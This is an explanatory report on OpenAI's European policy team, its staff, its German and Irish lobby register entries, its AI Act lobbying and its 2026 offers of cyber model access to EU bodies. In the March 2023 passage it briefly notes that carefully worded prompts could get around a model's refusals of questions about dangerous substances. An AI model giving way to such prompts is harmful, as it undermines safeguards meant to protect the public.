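# OpenAI's European policy staff, including Sandro Gianella

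## Who has represented OpenAI in EU policy?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has a policy team in Europe that deals with European Union institutions and national governments. The team is part of Global Affairs, the company's government relations department. Sandro Gianella built the team and led it from mid-2023 until early 2026, when he moved to OpenAI's International Strategy and Operations team. Tom Duff Gordon, who came from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has led policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) since spring 2026. The team has worked mainly on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. OpenAI began lobbying on it in 2022, before the team existed.

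### The AI Act and the people who write it

The AI Act sets duties according to risk, and two of its categories matter most to OpenAI. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Their providers have duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which may carry what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The European Commission explains that their providers will need risk assessments, good data, activity logs, documentation and human oversight before they can sell these systems.

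The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to adoption by Parliament and Council in June 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July and moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education. For AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

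The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, which gives OpenAI's staff a reason to work in Berlin and Dublin as well as Brussels.

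### The staff

Gianella joined OpenAI while the EU was still negotiating the Act. He had set up the EMEA public policy function at the payments company Stripe and had earlier worked in policy at Google, according to his speaker biography from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2025). Before that, he followed the G7 and G20 summits as an analyst for the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the G20 Research Group. While at OpenAI, he also belonged to the expert network of Atomico, a venture capital firm, and was a limited partner in Common Magic, according to the same biography. Through these roles he advised young European companies on regulatory strategy.

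Sandro Gianella's territory was larger than the EU. AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella*, a conference profile, lists Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia as the regions covered by his Policy & Partnerships team. The profile describes a job that combined regulation with strategic partnerships with governments and institutions. Several colleagues also had "Policy" and "Partnerships" in their titles.

Julie Lavet and Martin Signoux were working on European policy for OpenAI by the autumn of 2024. The Currency (2025), an Irish business publication, named both after obtaining documents about OpenAI's approaches to the Irish Department of Enterprise that autumn. It described Signoux as OpenAI's policy lead for Europe and Lavet as having a role covering the EU and partnerships. The first contact was a dinner at an AI industry event in Galway in September, and a formal meeting followed in early October.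 OpenAI wanted to make the case for its technology and to learn how Ireland would enforce the AI Act.

Olga Nowicka held OpenAI's Brussels post. *Bio of Olga Nowicka*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, lists her title as EU Policy & Partnerships Lead and her earlier employers as Microsoft and the business software company Workday. Her work before OpenAI included AI, data and lawful access, meaning the terms on which police and other authorities can obtain data.

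The other names come from the German lobby register, which doesn't give job titles or career histories. Guido Brinkel appears there in both 2025 and 2026, Philipp Mühl only in 2025, and Jakob Kucharczyk and Rafaela Nicolazzi only in 2026. *Rafaela Nicolazzi*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes someone who joined Google in 2012 and led its international privacy policy work for Europe from Brussels. This is probably the same person, but the profile does not mention OpenAI, and the match is based only on the name and field. Ireland has its own representative, Derek Nolan, who was Policy & Partnerships Lead by July 2026.

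Duff Gordon's appointment became public in mid-April 2026. Shopifreaks' *Coinbase's VP of international policy Tom Duff Gordon is leaving* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reported it on 14 April, and a Coinbase spokesperson confirmed it to TokenPost in *Tom Duff Gordon Leaves Coinbase to Join OpenAI*. People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy* gives his full title as Vice President and Head of EMEA Policy. He had spent nearly four years at Coinbase as vice president of international policy, and before that more than eight at the bank Credit Suisse.

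Duff Gordon ran government relations and regulatory policy for Credit Suisse across the EU and the UK, according to The Block's *Tom Duff Gordon*. He also co-chaired the European public policy committee of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a bank lobby. Shopifreaks and TokenPost both call him a former banker, which understates this policy experience. OpenAI therefore replaced a technology policy specialist with someone who had learned the EU institutions through financial regulation, though both had already done similar work for other companies.

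### Dublin

OpenAI's Irish office began as less than a headquarters. *OpenAI to set up Dublin office before year-end* (The Irish Times, September 2023) quoted Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, calling Ireland "a good place to start in terms of European expansion". Kwon also said that OpenAI was talking to data protection regulators across Europe and would have done so even without an Irish office.

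OpenAI advertised nine jobs there. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) named five of them: an Irish policy and partnerships lead, an associate general counsel for EMEA, a European media relations lead, a privacy programme manager and a privacy software engineer. Judging by these titles, the company was hiring for government relations, law, press and privacy at the same time. It had already clashed with the Italian and Spanish data protection authorities.

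David Meyer, who wrote the Fortune piece, inferred that OpenAI also had a political motive for the office. Irish ministers had warmly welcomed the announcement, and Ireland's government, as a member of the Council, was then helping to settle the final text of the AI Act. The reasons Kwon gave were Irish talent and the country's national AI strategy.

Kwon told Reuters at the time that Dublin would not be the European headquarters, but it later became one. In February 2024 the subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, took over as the direct provider of OpenAI's services to users in the EU, as The Currency reported in *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. Until then it had only represented the company under data protection law. This probably explains why the German and Irish lobby registers list the Irish company and not its American parent.

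By January 2026 the office had 55 employees, according to The Irish Times' *Fewer Irish people using ChatGPT than in other countries, OpenAI told Taoiseach* (2026). Six months later it had more than 100, and OpenAI announced 250 more jobs over two years and a new building in the Dublin docklands. *OpenAI announces new EU HQ and 250 additional jobs in Ireland* (2026), a press release from the landlord, IPUT, lists sales, engineering, finance, privacy and legal work among the new roles. It does not mention policy, though Duff Gordon and Nolan attended the announcement alongside the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister.

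OpenAI's executives also deal with governments directly. In 2025 the company asked for a meeting with the Taoiseach and sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. She told him that 28 percent of people in Ireland used ChatGPT every week, compared with 50 percent in the leading countries. In October OpenAI asked for a second meeting, this time with Kwon, but the government declined because of diary commitments. The Irish Times learned of both requests from records released under freedom of information law.

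### Germany's lobby register

A lobby register is a public list in which organisations declare who lobbies for them, on which issues and, in some countries, how much they spend. Germany's register covers lobbying of the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government, so it excludes what OpenAI spends on lobbying in Brussels, Paris or Dublin.

OpenAI's presence in the Bundestag's register began with *Sandro Gianella* (2024), an entry dated 12 April 2024 in Gianella's own name, as a natural person. It describes the job as representing OpenAI's interests to governments and regulators, and lists the aim as the AI Act and its implementation in Germany. By July, the same registration number belonged to OpenAI Ireland, and the Bundestag's *EU AI Act* (2024) listed a broader aim of "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe (translated).

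Two later versions, both titled *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (Bundestag, 2025 and 2026), show how the list of people and the money changed.

| Version | Lobbyists | Year of the figures | Spending (euros) | Full-time posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 April 2024 | Gianella | 2023 | 1–10,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 December 2025 | Gianella, Lavet, Brinkel, Mühl | 2024 | 10,001–20,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 August 2026 | Lavet, Brinkel, Duff Gordon, Signoux, Kucharczyk (misspelt "Kucharzcyk"), Nicolazzi | 2025 | 180,001–190,000 | 0.25 |

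The August 2026 version lists the lobbyists of that summer beside the spending for 2025, when Duff Gordon still worked for Coinbase. The number of posts measures time spent lobbying rather than the size of the team, so a figure of 0.25 means that everyone's German lobbying in 2025 added up to a little over one working day a week.

OpenAI's lobbying spending rose at least ninefold between 2024 and 2025 while staff time rose by a quarter, so salaries for the extra hours can hardly explain the increase. Payments to outside consultants could, since OpenAI declared in the December version that it lobbied exclusively by itself and added in August that it also commissioned third parties. But this is a guess, because the company gave no breakdown of the sum.

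At least one consultancy had worked for OpenAI in Berlin before then. GC Germany GmbH declared a mandate from OpenAI Ireland on 2 October 2024, concerning the translation of the AI Act into German law. The consultancy says in the Bundestag's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025) that it advises OpenAI on political developments and on how to approach politicians and officials, and that it contacts members of the Bundestag, their staff and the staff of federal ministries on OpenAI's behalf. GC Germany assigned two people to the work, its managing director Mohamad Hamzé and Philipp Mühl.

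That version of the record was current for seven minutes, from 11:39 to 11:46 on 28 October 2025, and gives no end date for the mandate. Five weeks later, Mühl was on OpenAI's own list. The dates fit two explanations. Mühl may have moved from the consultancy to OpenAI and the mandate may have lapsed, in which case OpenAI's December declaration that it used no third parties was accurate. Or GC Germany may still have been working for OpenAI in December, in which case the declaration was incomplete. By August 2026, Mühl was no longer on OpenAI's list.

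OpenAI describes its activities as conversations with members of the Bundestag and the federal government, and meetings with decision-makers at events, hearings and conferences. By August 2026 it had joined two associations, the digital industry body Bitkom and GovTech Deutschland. It had also kept its first aim, now under the heading of a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany, and added a second. The Bundestag's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) records that OpenAI wants Germany to set up an AI safety institute and offers its experience from abroad.

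### Ireland's register and the EU's

OpenAI Ireland joined the Irish lobbying register on 4 November 2024, a few weeks after the meeting with the Department of Enterprise. Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)* (2024) lists Lavet as the responsible person. Irish returns give the number of contacts but not the costs. In one return, Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)*, the company declared two virtual meetings. In another Lobbying.ie return, it declared an hour-long conversation at the annual conference of IDA Ireland, the state agency that seeks to attract foreign investors.

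A third Lobbying.ie return covers a visit to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister. It also records that a minister, Niamh Smyth, attended an event OpenAI held for small businesses at Dogpatch Labs. Such contacts, in which OpenAI offers training and access and ministers attend, are part of what "partnerships" means in the staff's job titles.

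Several searches have failed to find OpenAI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, which the Commission, Parliament and Council run together and in which organisations declare their own lobbying costs. The company may still be registered, but without its entry there is no reliable figure for its lobbying costs or staff in Brussels, or for its total number of meetings with the Commission. The German sums cannot be used to estimate its EU spending. Meta declares 10 million euros or more a year in the EU register and Microsoft 7 million, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), and neither amount could be estimated from a German entry.

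Even an entry in the register might be inaccurate. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, complains that the register is full of inaccurate data and has too few staff to check it. Records of meetings also have gaps. As Transparency International EU explains in *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), members of the European Parliament may log the same organisation under several different names, and only slightly more than half of them follow the practice that lets researchers match a meeting to a registered lobbyist.

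On 24 September 2025, OpenAI met the office of Teresa Ribera, the European commissioner in charge of competition. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025), which draws on notes of the meeting, OpenAI complained that it was difficult to compete with entrenched companies and pressed the officials to stop large platforms from locking in their customers. Its concerns were about Google, Apple and Microsoft.

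## How does the European team fit into OpenAI's global affairs leadership?

The European policy team is part of Global Affairs, which Chris Lehane runs as OpenAI's Chief Global Affairs Officer. Judging by job titles, Tom Duff Gordon, who heads the team, probably reports to Ann O'Leary, the Vice President of Global Policy, who probably reports to Lehane. George Osborne, the head of OpenAI for Countries, and Emmanuel Marill, the managing director for EMEA, also deal with European governments.

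### From Makanju to Lehane and O'Leary

When Gianella arrived in mid-2023, Anna Makanju was Vice President of Global Affairs. The Obama Foundation's speaker profile *Anna Makanju* describes the job as leading OpenAI's policy and engagement strategy. The global affairs department grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, and OpenAI wanted 50 by the end of that year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*, which relays a Financial Times report. It's not clear whether the department reached 50, or how many of the 35 worked on Europe.

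David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, told the Financial Times that ChatGPT already had 100 million users when the company had three people doing public policy. When senior people asked for a conversation, he said, "there was nobody who could pick up the phone". OpenAI then placed staff where AI legislation was most advanced, including Belgium and Ireland. In the first quarter of 2024, it still spent only $340,000 on lobbying the American government, while Google spent $3.1 million and Meta $7.6 million.

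Makanju had worked on European policy for the American government. Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju* lists eight years in the Obama administration, followed by work on technology regulation at Facebook and SpaceX. Another profile, also titled *Anna Makanju*, says she was special adviser on Europe and Eurasia to then Vice President Joe Biden and chief of staff for European and NATO policy at the Pentagon. Gianella very likely reported to Makanju, since the department was small and she led its policy work. But the sources confirm only the posts they held, and there could have been someone between them.

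Lehane's appointment as vice president of global policy became public in August 2024. He sat on OpenAI's executive team, according to Tanna's *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy*, a Reuters item based on a New York Times report. He had been policy chief at Airbnb and had worked in Bill Clinton's White House. He later became Chief Global Affairs Officer, though the date is uncertain, and still held that title in November 2026.

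It is unclear when Makanju stopped running the department. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, lists Makanju's last post at OpenAI as Vice President of Global Impact but doesn't say when it began. For some time after August 2024, OpenAI may therefore have had one vice president for global affairs and another for global policy, and Gianella could have reported to either. Makanju joined the Foundation in mid-April 2026 as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, a job that involves helping charities and other civil society groups use AI. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju opened that work with a $100 million commitment on health, which is unrelated to lobbying in Brussels.

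O'Leary joined OpenAI in January 2026, shortly before Gianella left the European post. *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), an announcement from her former law firm, Jenner & Block, calls her position "newly created" and says she will lead policy worldwide. Her job title is nearly the same as the one Lehane received in 2024. OpenAI had probably promoted Lehane and then recreated his old job beneath him, which would put an extra layer of management between the European team and the top of the department.

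O'Leary had been chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom and had worked in the White House, Congress and San Francisco's city government. OpenAI was already a client of the firm. In these sources, neither O'Leary's career nor Lehane's includes a European policy post like Makanju's. Duff Gordon has worked for years on EU financial regulation, experience that the two people above him seem to lack.

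### From explaining AI to campaigning?

When Lehane took over from Makanju, OpenAI's policy staff arguably stopped explaining the technology and began running political campaigns. There is good evidence that they began campaigning in the United States, but much less that they did so in Europe.

In the June 2024 interview that PYMNTS relays, Makanju said that OpenAI had not set out to "quash regulations", because its goal was to benefit humanity and not to maximise profit. This is a lobbyist's description of the employer's motives, and OpenAI had been seeking changes to the draft AI Act since 2022. Robinson's story about the unanswered phone suggests that much of the early work was responding to people who wanted to talk, but the job also involved persuasion before Lehane came.

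Lehane works much more openly like an election strategist. On 2 November 2026, the day before the American midterm elections, Politico published his memo "2028: The AI Election". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reports that the memo sets out five questions for presidential candidates and cites Lehane's own polling, in which 66 percent of voters supported continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24 percent favoured a pause. Lehane also counted how many Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres. He warned that backing a moratorium on data centres could hurt a candidate later, as voting for the Iraq war in 2002 had.

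Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had recruited lobbyists and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, and described its approach as global and "styled on political campaigns". By September, OpenAI was hiring people to work on individual American states, including a Republican policy veteran from Meta for the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough large states adopt similar rules, those rules become a national standard in practice.

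Bloomberg's word "global" is harder to support. No European counterpart to the 2028 memo, with its polling or advice to candidates, has come to light. OpenAI's German register entries describe ordinary lobbying and don't show what the higher spending in 2025 paid for. On this evidence, the European work has grown and become more expensive but has not become an American-style campaign.

### Osborne, Marill and the policy team

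Gianella's team handled both regulation and partnerships with governments. In December 2025 Osborne, a former British finance minister who is much better known than Gianella, joined OpenAI and became the public face of the partnerships. He leads OpenAI for Countries, which makes agreements with national governments on infrastructure, education and the adoption of OpenAI's products.

Osborne's role extends far beyond Europe. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* on Osborne's case for putting OpenAI data centres in Canada. The programme is also more affected by commercial decisions than a position paper on the AI Act would be. In April, OpenAI paused its project in Britain, where Osborne once ran the Treasury.

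Marill's appointment followed on 22 April 2026. He came from a similar regional job at Airbnb, Lehane's former employer, and works from Paris. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026) describes him as OpenAI's top executive in the region. OpenAI linked the hire to rising demand for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so the post is mainly commercial. Bloomberg also mentions growing political concern in Europe about dependence on American AI, which a regional head selling to European companies and public bodies will have to address.

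Broadly, Duff Gordon's team deals with legislation and regulators, Osborne with offers to governments, and Marill with the business. These boundaries are loose. Duff Gordon attended the July jobs announcement in Dublin, for example, which was as much a business event as a political one. It is also unclear from the titles whether Osborne belongs to Lehane's department, or whether Duff Gordon answers to Marill on regional matters as well as to O'Leary on policy.

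### The offer of model access in May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced that its Claude Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The EU wanted access, but Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which did not include EU institutions. On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of its own security model, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Such a model helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, but an attacker could use the same abilities to break in, so OpenAI restricted it to vetted security teams.

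Osborne's letter to the Commission and the member states became public four days later, on 11 May. Landauro's Reuters report quotes OpenAI's promise in the letter to work with European policymakers, institutions and businesses through an "OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan". Newman and Figueiredo (2026) report in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* that OpenAI planned to offer the AI Office both GPT-5.5 and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. Quartz (2026) adds that businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities were also to get the specialised model. Reuters called this "open access", which overstates what was a limited preview for vetted users.

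Osborne signed the letter, and LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* identifies him as OpenAI's lead executive in the discussions. It quotes him as wanting Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure to be "properly defended". OpenAI had also begun to contact member states. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reports that the access was provided through OpenAI for Countries.

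The letter came from Osborne rather than the regional head of policy. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was offering governments a product, which is what OpenAI for Countries does. A former finance minister may also get a quicker hearing from national governments. Timing could have mattered too, since Duff Gordon's appointment had become public less than four weeks earlier. The policy team may well have drafted the letter or arranged the meetings, but the only documented facts are that Osborne led and signed. The case is therefore weak evidence that the policy team has lost influence.

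Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer the same day and contrasted it with four or five meetings with Anthropic that had not yet reached the question of access. More meetings with OpenAI were due that week, but Regnier couldn't yet say who would receive the model. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) lists three candidates: ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; the AI Office; and DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy.

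OpenAI received a public compliment at its rival's expense a month after the Commission said that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on AI companies to volunteer access. That was accurate in May, when the AI Office could not yet demand access. Regnier said that once it could, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to.

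Meanwhile, OpenAI extended the offer to companies, with Marill speaking on its behalf. Devdiscourse's *OpenAI Expands Cyber Defence with European Partnerships* names Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA among those receiving GPT-5.5-Cyber, and reports Marill's argument that OpenAI had to balance wide access against safety. By 22 June, OpenAI's own list of cybersecurity partners included France, Germany, Poland and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), but it gave no detail on what each partnership involved.

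The European Commission did not want to keep relying on such offers. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 7 July, it complains that foreign companies often decide who may use the most capable models, by criteria they don't disclose. It promises a "Blueprint" by the end of the year for how providers can grant access to European authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers. The Blueprint will create no new duties for providers, but it should include plans for what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. Until 30 June, a week before the plan's date, an American government directive had forced Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 switched off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

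A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber and now also had GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, so OpenAI delivered what Osborne had offered, at least on speed. Mythos took five months from Anthropic's first announcement to reach the agency, according to The Next Web's calculation in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

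The Next Web also treats ENISA's testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. That seems to confuse voluntary testing with supervision under the Act. The AI Office supervises AI models, not ENISA, and OpenAI had volunteered access before the Office could demand it. An agency can have a model to test while the regulator still lacks information it needs. The Commission's July plan similarly distinguishes trying out models for cyber defence from checking whether their providers comply with the law.

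That same month, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

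## What has OpenAI asked for on the AI Act, and what did it get?

OpenAI's first and most important request was that the AI Act not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The 2024 law doesn't, but it imposes separate duties on the companies that provide them. OpenAI has since accepted those duties, signed the Code of Practice and asked for simpler rules across EU digital law. It got part of that in 2026, when the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. It is hard to show that OpenAI's lobbying caused any of this.

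### The first requests

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, a year before Gianella joined the company. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed this early lobbying in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents the Commission released under freedom of information rules. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, OpenAI worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, and that more and more systems would fall into that category by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the visitors expressed the usual Big Tech fear of "overregulation" but did not say what kind of regulation they wanted.

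In September 2022, OpenAI wrote a seven-page White Paper for officials at the Commission and the Council. It argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. If the model itself is high-risk, OpenAI must meet the strict duties whatever its customers do with it, but if only the use is high-risk, most of the burden falls on the company that builds, say, a hiring tool on the model.

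The White Paper also described OpenAI's precautions, such as a ban on generating images of specific individuals and work on tools to detect AI-generated pictures. Perrigo read this as suggesting that such precautions should be enough to keep OpenAI's systems out of the high-risk category. OpenAI's specific requests had the following outcomes.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
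| --- | --- |
| Do not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Granted in effect, but providers have separate duties, which are heavier for models with systemic risk |
| Drop an amendment on AI output that could pass as human | The amendment is absent, and the Act relies on disclosure and labelling |
| Let providers update systems quickly for safety reasons, without a lengthy assessment first | High-risk systems need a new assessment after a substantial modification, while general-purpose models need no approval before release |
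| Leave out minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | Both fields stay on the high-risk list, with an exemption for systems that only prepare or assist human decisions |

The exemption in the last row is the closest match between a request and a result. It covers systems that do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that a version of it entered the draft after OpenAI raised the issue, and that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

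OpenAI went back to the Commission on 31 March 2023 to demonstrate ChatGPT's safety features. An employee stressed the value of "learning by operating", meaning that the company releases a model and adjusts it based on how the public uses it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct a model to refuse questions about dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that this was only partly true, because researchers had already shown that carefully worded prompts could get around such refusals.

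Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. He had many criticisms of the Act, and told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave. Critics still cite it. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, for example, presents it as a public threat. If it was a threat, it doesn't seem to have worked, since within weeks the Parliament voted for new duties on what it then called foundation models.

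### One amendment from start to finish

TIME treated the item in the second row of the table as a lobbying success. In 2022 lawmakers were considering a draft amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if it produced text or images that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Almost any competent chatbot or image generator can do that. OpenAI objected that the wording would "inadvertently" make its models high-risk and recommended scrapping it. The company preferred to rely on another part of the draft, which would have required providers to label AI-generated content and tell people when they were dealing with a machine.

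The text that the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 no longer contained the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, after reading the White Paper at TIME's request. Chander thought OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to disguise a financial interest in weaker rules. Leufer said OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed to make those measures a legal minimum.

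OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper. A spokesperson said the company had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft law based on that experience. The spokesperson added that the law had "evolved substantially" since then. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the late addition of foundation models as a separate category. In its reply, the company did not dispute the content of the White Paper or what happened to the amendment.

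Still, the order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI influenced the text. Microsoft and Google, which had much larger lobbying operations, had made similar arguments that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use. OpenAI addressed the White Paper to the Commission and the Council, whereas the text without the amendment came from the Parliament. OpenAI may have lobbied members of the Parliament as well, but the documents TIME obtained came from the Commission and would not necessarily show it. The labelling rule OpenAI preferred was already in the draft, so the lawmakers did not need OpenAI to suggest it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the White Paper and the vote, which gave them a strong reason of their own to rethink how the law should handle such systems.

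The June 2023 text was the Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, although TIME also called it "final". The amendment could have returned during those negotiations but did not. The 2024 law requires providers to let people know that they are talking to an AI system and to mark synthetic content, but it does not make a system high-risk merely because its output looks human. OpenAI therefore got what it wanted on this point. The evidence is good enough to say that OpenAI asked for the change and benefited from it, but not that the change would have failed without OpenAI.

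The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker than it first looks. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He could want that and still think a rule covering every convincing chatbot was too broad. Leufer's version of the criticism is harder to answer, because it concerns the precautions OpenAI said it was already taking.

### From the law to the Code of Practice

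On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, OpenAI published *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, which asks for no changes to the law and is mostly advice to customers. It warns that a business building on an OpenAI model can become a provider itself, for instance by selling the resulting system under its own trademark. The White Paper had argued for roughly this division of responsibility.

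The primer also describes OpenAI's duties as a model provider, which include providing technical documentation, information for businesses that build on a model and a summary of the training content. It places models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations in the systemic-risk category, and adds that their providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. OpenAI expected most of the detail to come from a code of practice, so it had reason to try to influence the Code next.

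In September 2024 the company also signed the three core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for the period before the law applied. The commitments, which would have required little of OpenAI, were to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map likely high-risk uses "to the extent feasible" and to teach its staff about AI.

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with the AI Office, and OpenAI took part. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, criticised the process in an April 2025 report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on lobbying papers and interviews with participants. Their main complaint was that model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most of the nearly 1,000 participants had far fewer chances to be heard.

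That evidence is about providers as a group. OpenAI was in the group with better access, but the evidence does not show which sentences of the Code, if any, changed at its request. Some of the inequality comes from the Act itself, which allows the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up codes and gives civil society, academics and other businesses a supporting role.

Critics also say the industry's access affected the result. According to Tech Policy Press, the final Code was much weaker, with softer obligations on copyright and discrimination risk. In its July 2025 update to the primer, OpenAI described the process as months of collective effort by experts, civil society and industry.

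OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made this conditional on the AI Board, where the member states sit, formally approving the current version. The update to the primer, published the same day, refers simply to a "decision to sign". The condition protected OpenAI against late changes to the text, and it lapsed when the Code passed its assessment on 1 August. OpenAI has since described itself as the first American company to sign.

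OpenAI also made new requests in the announcement. It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses, and it asked the EU to examine how regulation affected the availability of AI's "raw materials", including energy and training data. Access to training data depends largely on copyright, so OpenAI was accepting a Code with a copyright chapter while asking the EU to reconsider the rules around it. Most of the rest of the announcement promoted OpenAI for Countries.

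### Asking for simpler rules

In April 2025, before it signed the Code, OpenAI used its first EU Economic Blueprint to call on EU policymakers to simplify the digital rulebook, remove redundant proposals and harmonise what remained. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* quotes a stronger passage urging policymakers to "reset and rethink" how they regulated AI. OpenAI counted about 100 technology laws and 270 regulators.

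In the Blueprint, OpenAI said it supported the AI Act's central aim of making AI safe, and it did not ask the EU to repeal the law. It criticized the number of overlapping rules and authorities. This overlap affected OpenAI directly, as it had dealt with several national data protection authorities and had been fined millions of euros in Italy in 2024. heise's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* also reports that OpenAI supported the Act and wanted a "Digital Simplification Package".

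Other proposals would have cost public money, such as a 1 billion euro fund for pilot projects and an increase of at least 300 percent in the EU's computing capacity by 2030. The Decoder pointed out that the document made many demands but contained few firm commitments from OpenAI. It also saw a double standard in OpenAI favouring strict export controls on advanced models in the United States and deregulation in Europe. A company can support both without contradiction because they are different kinds of policy, but the stronger criticism is that both would help OpenAI.

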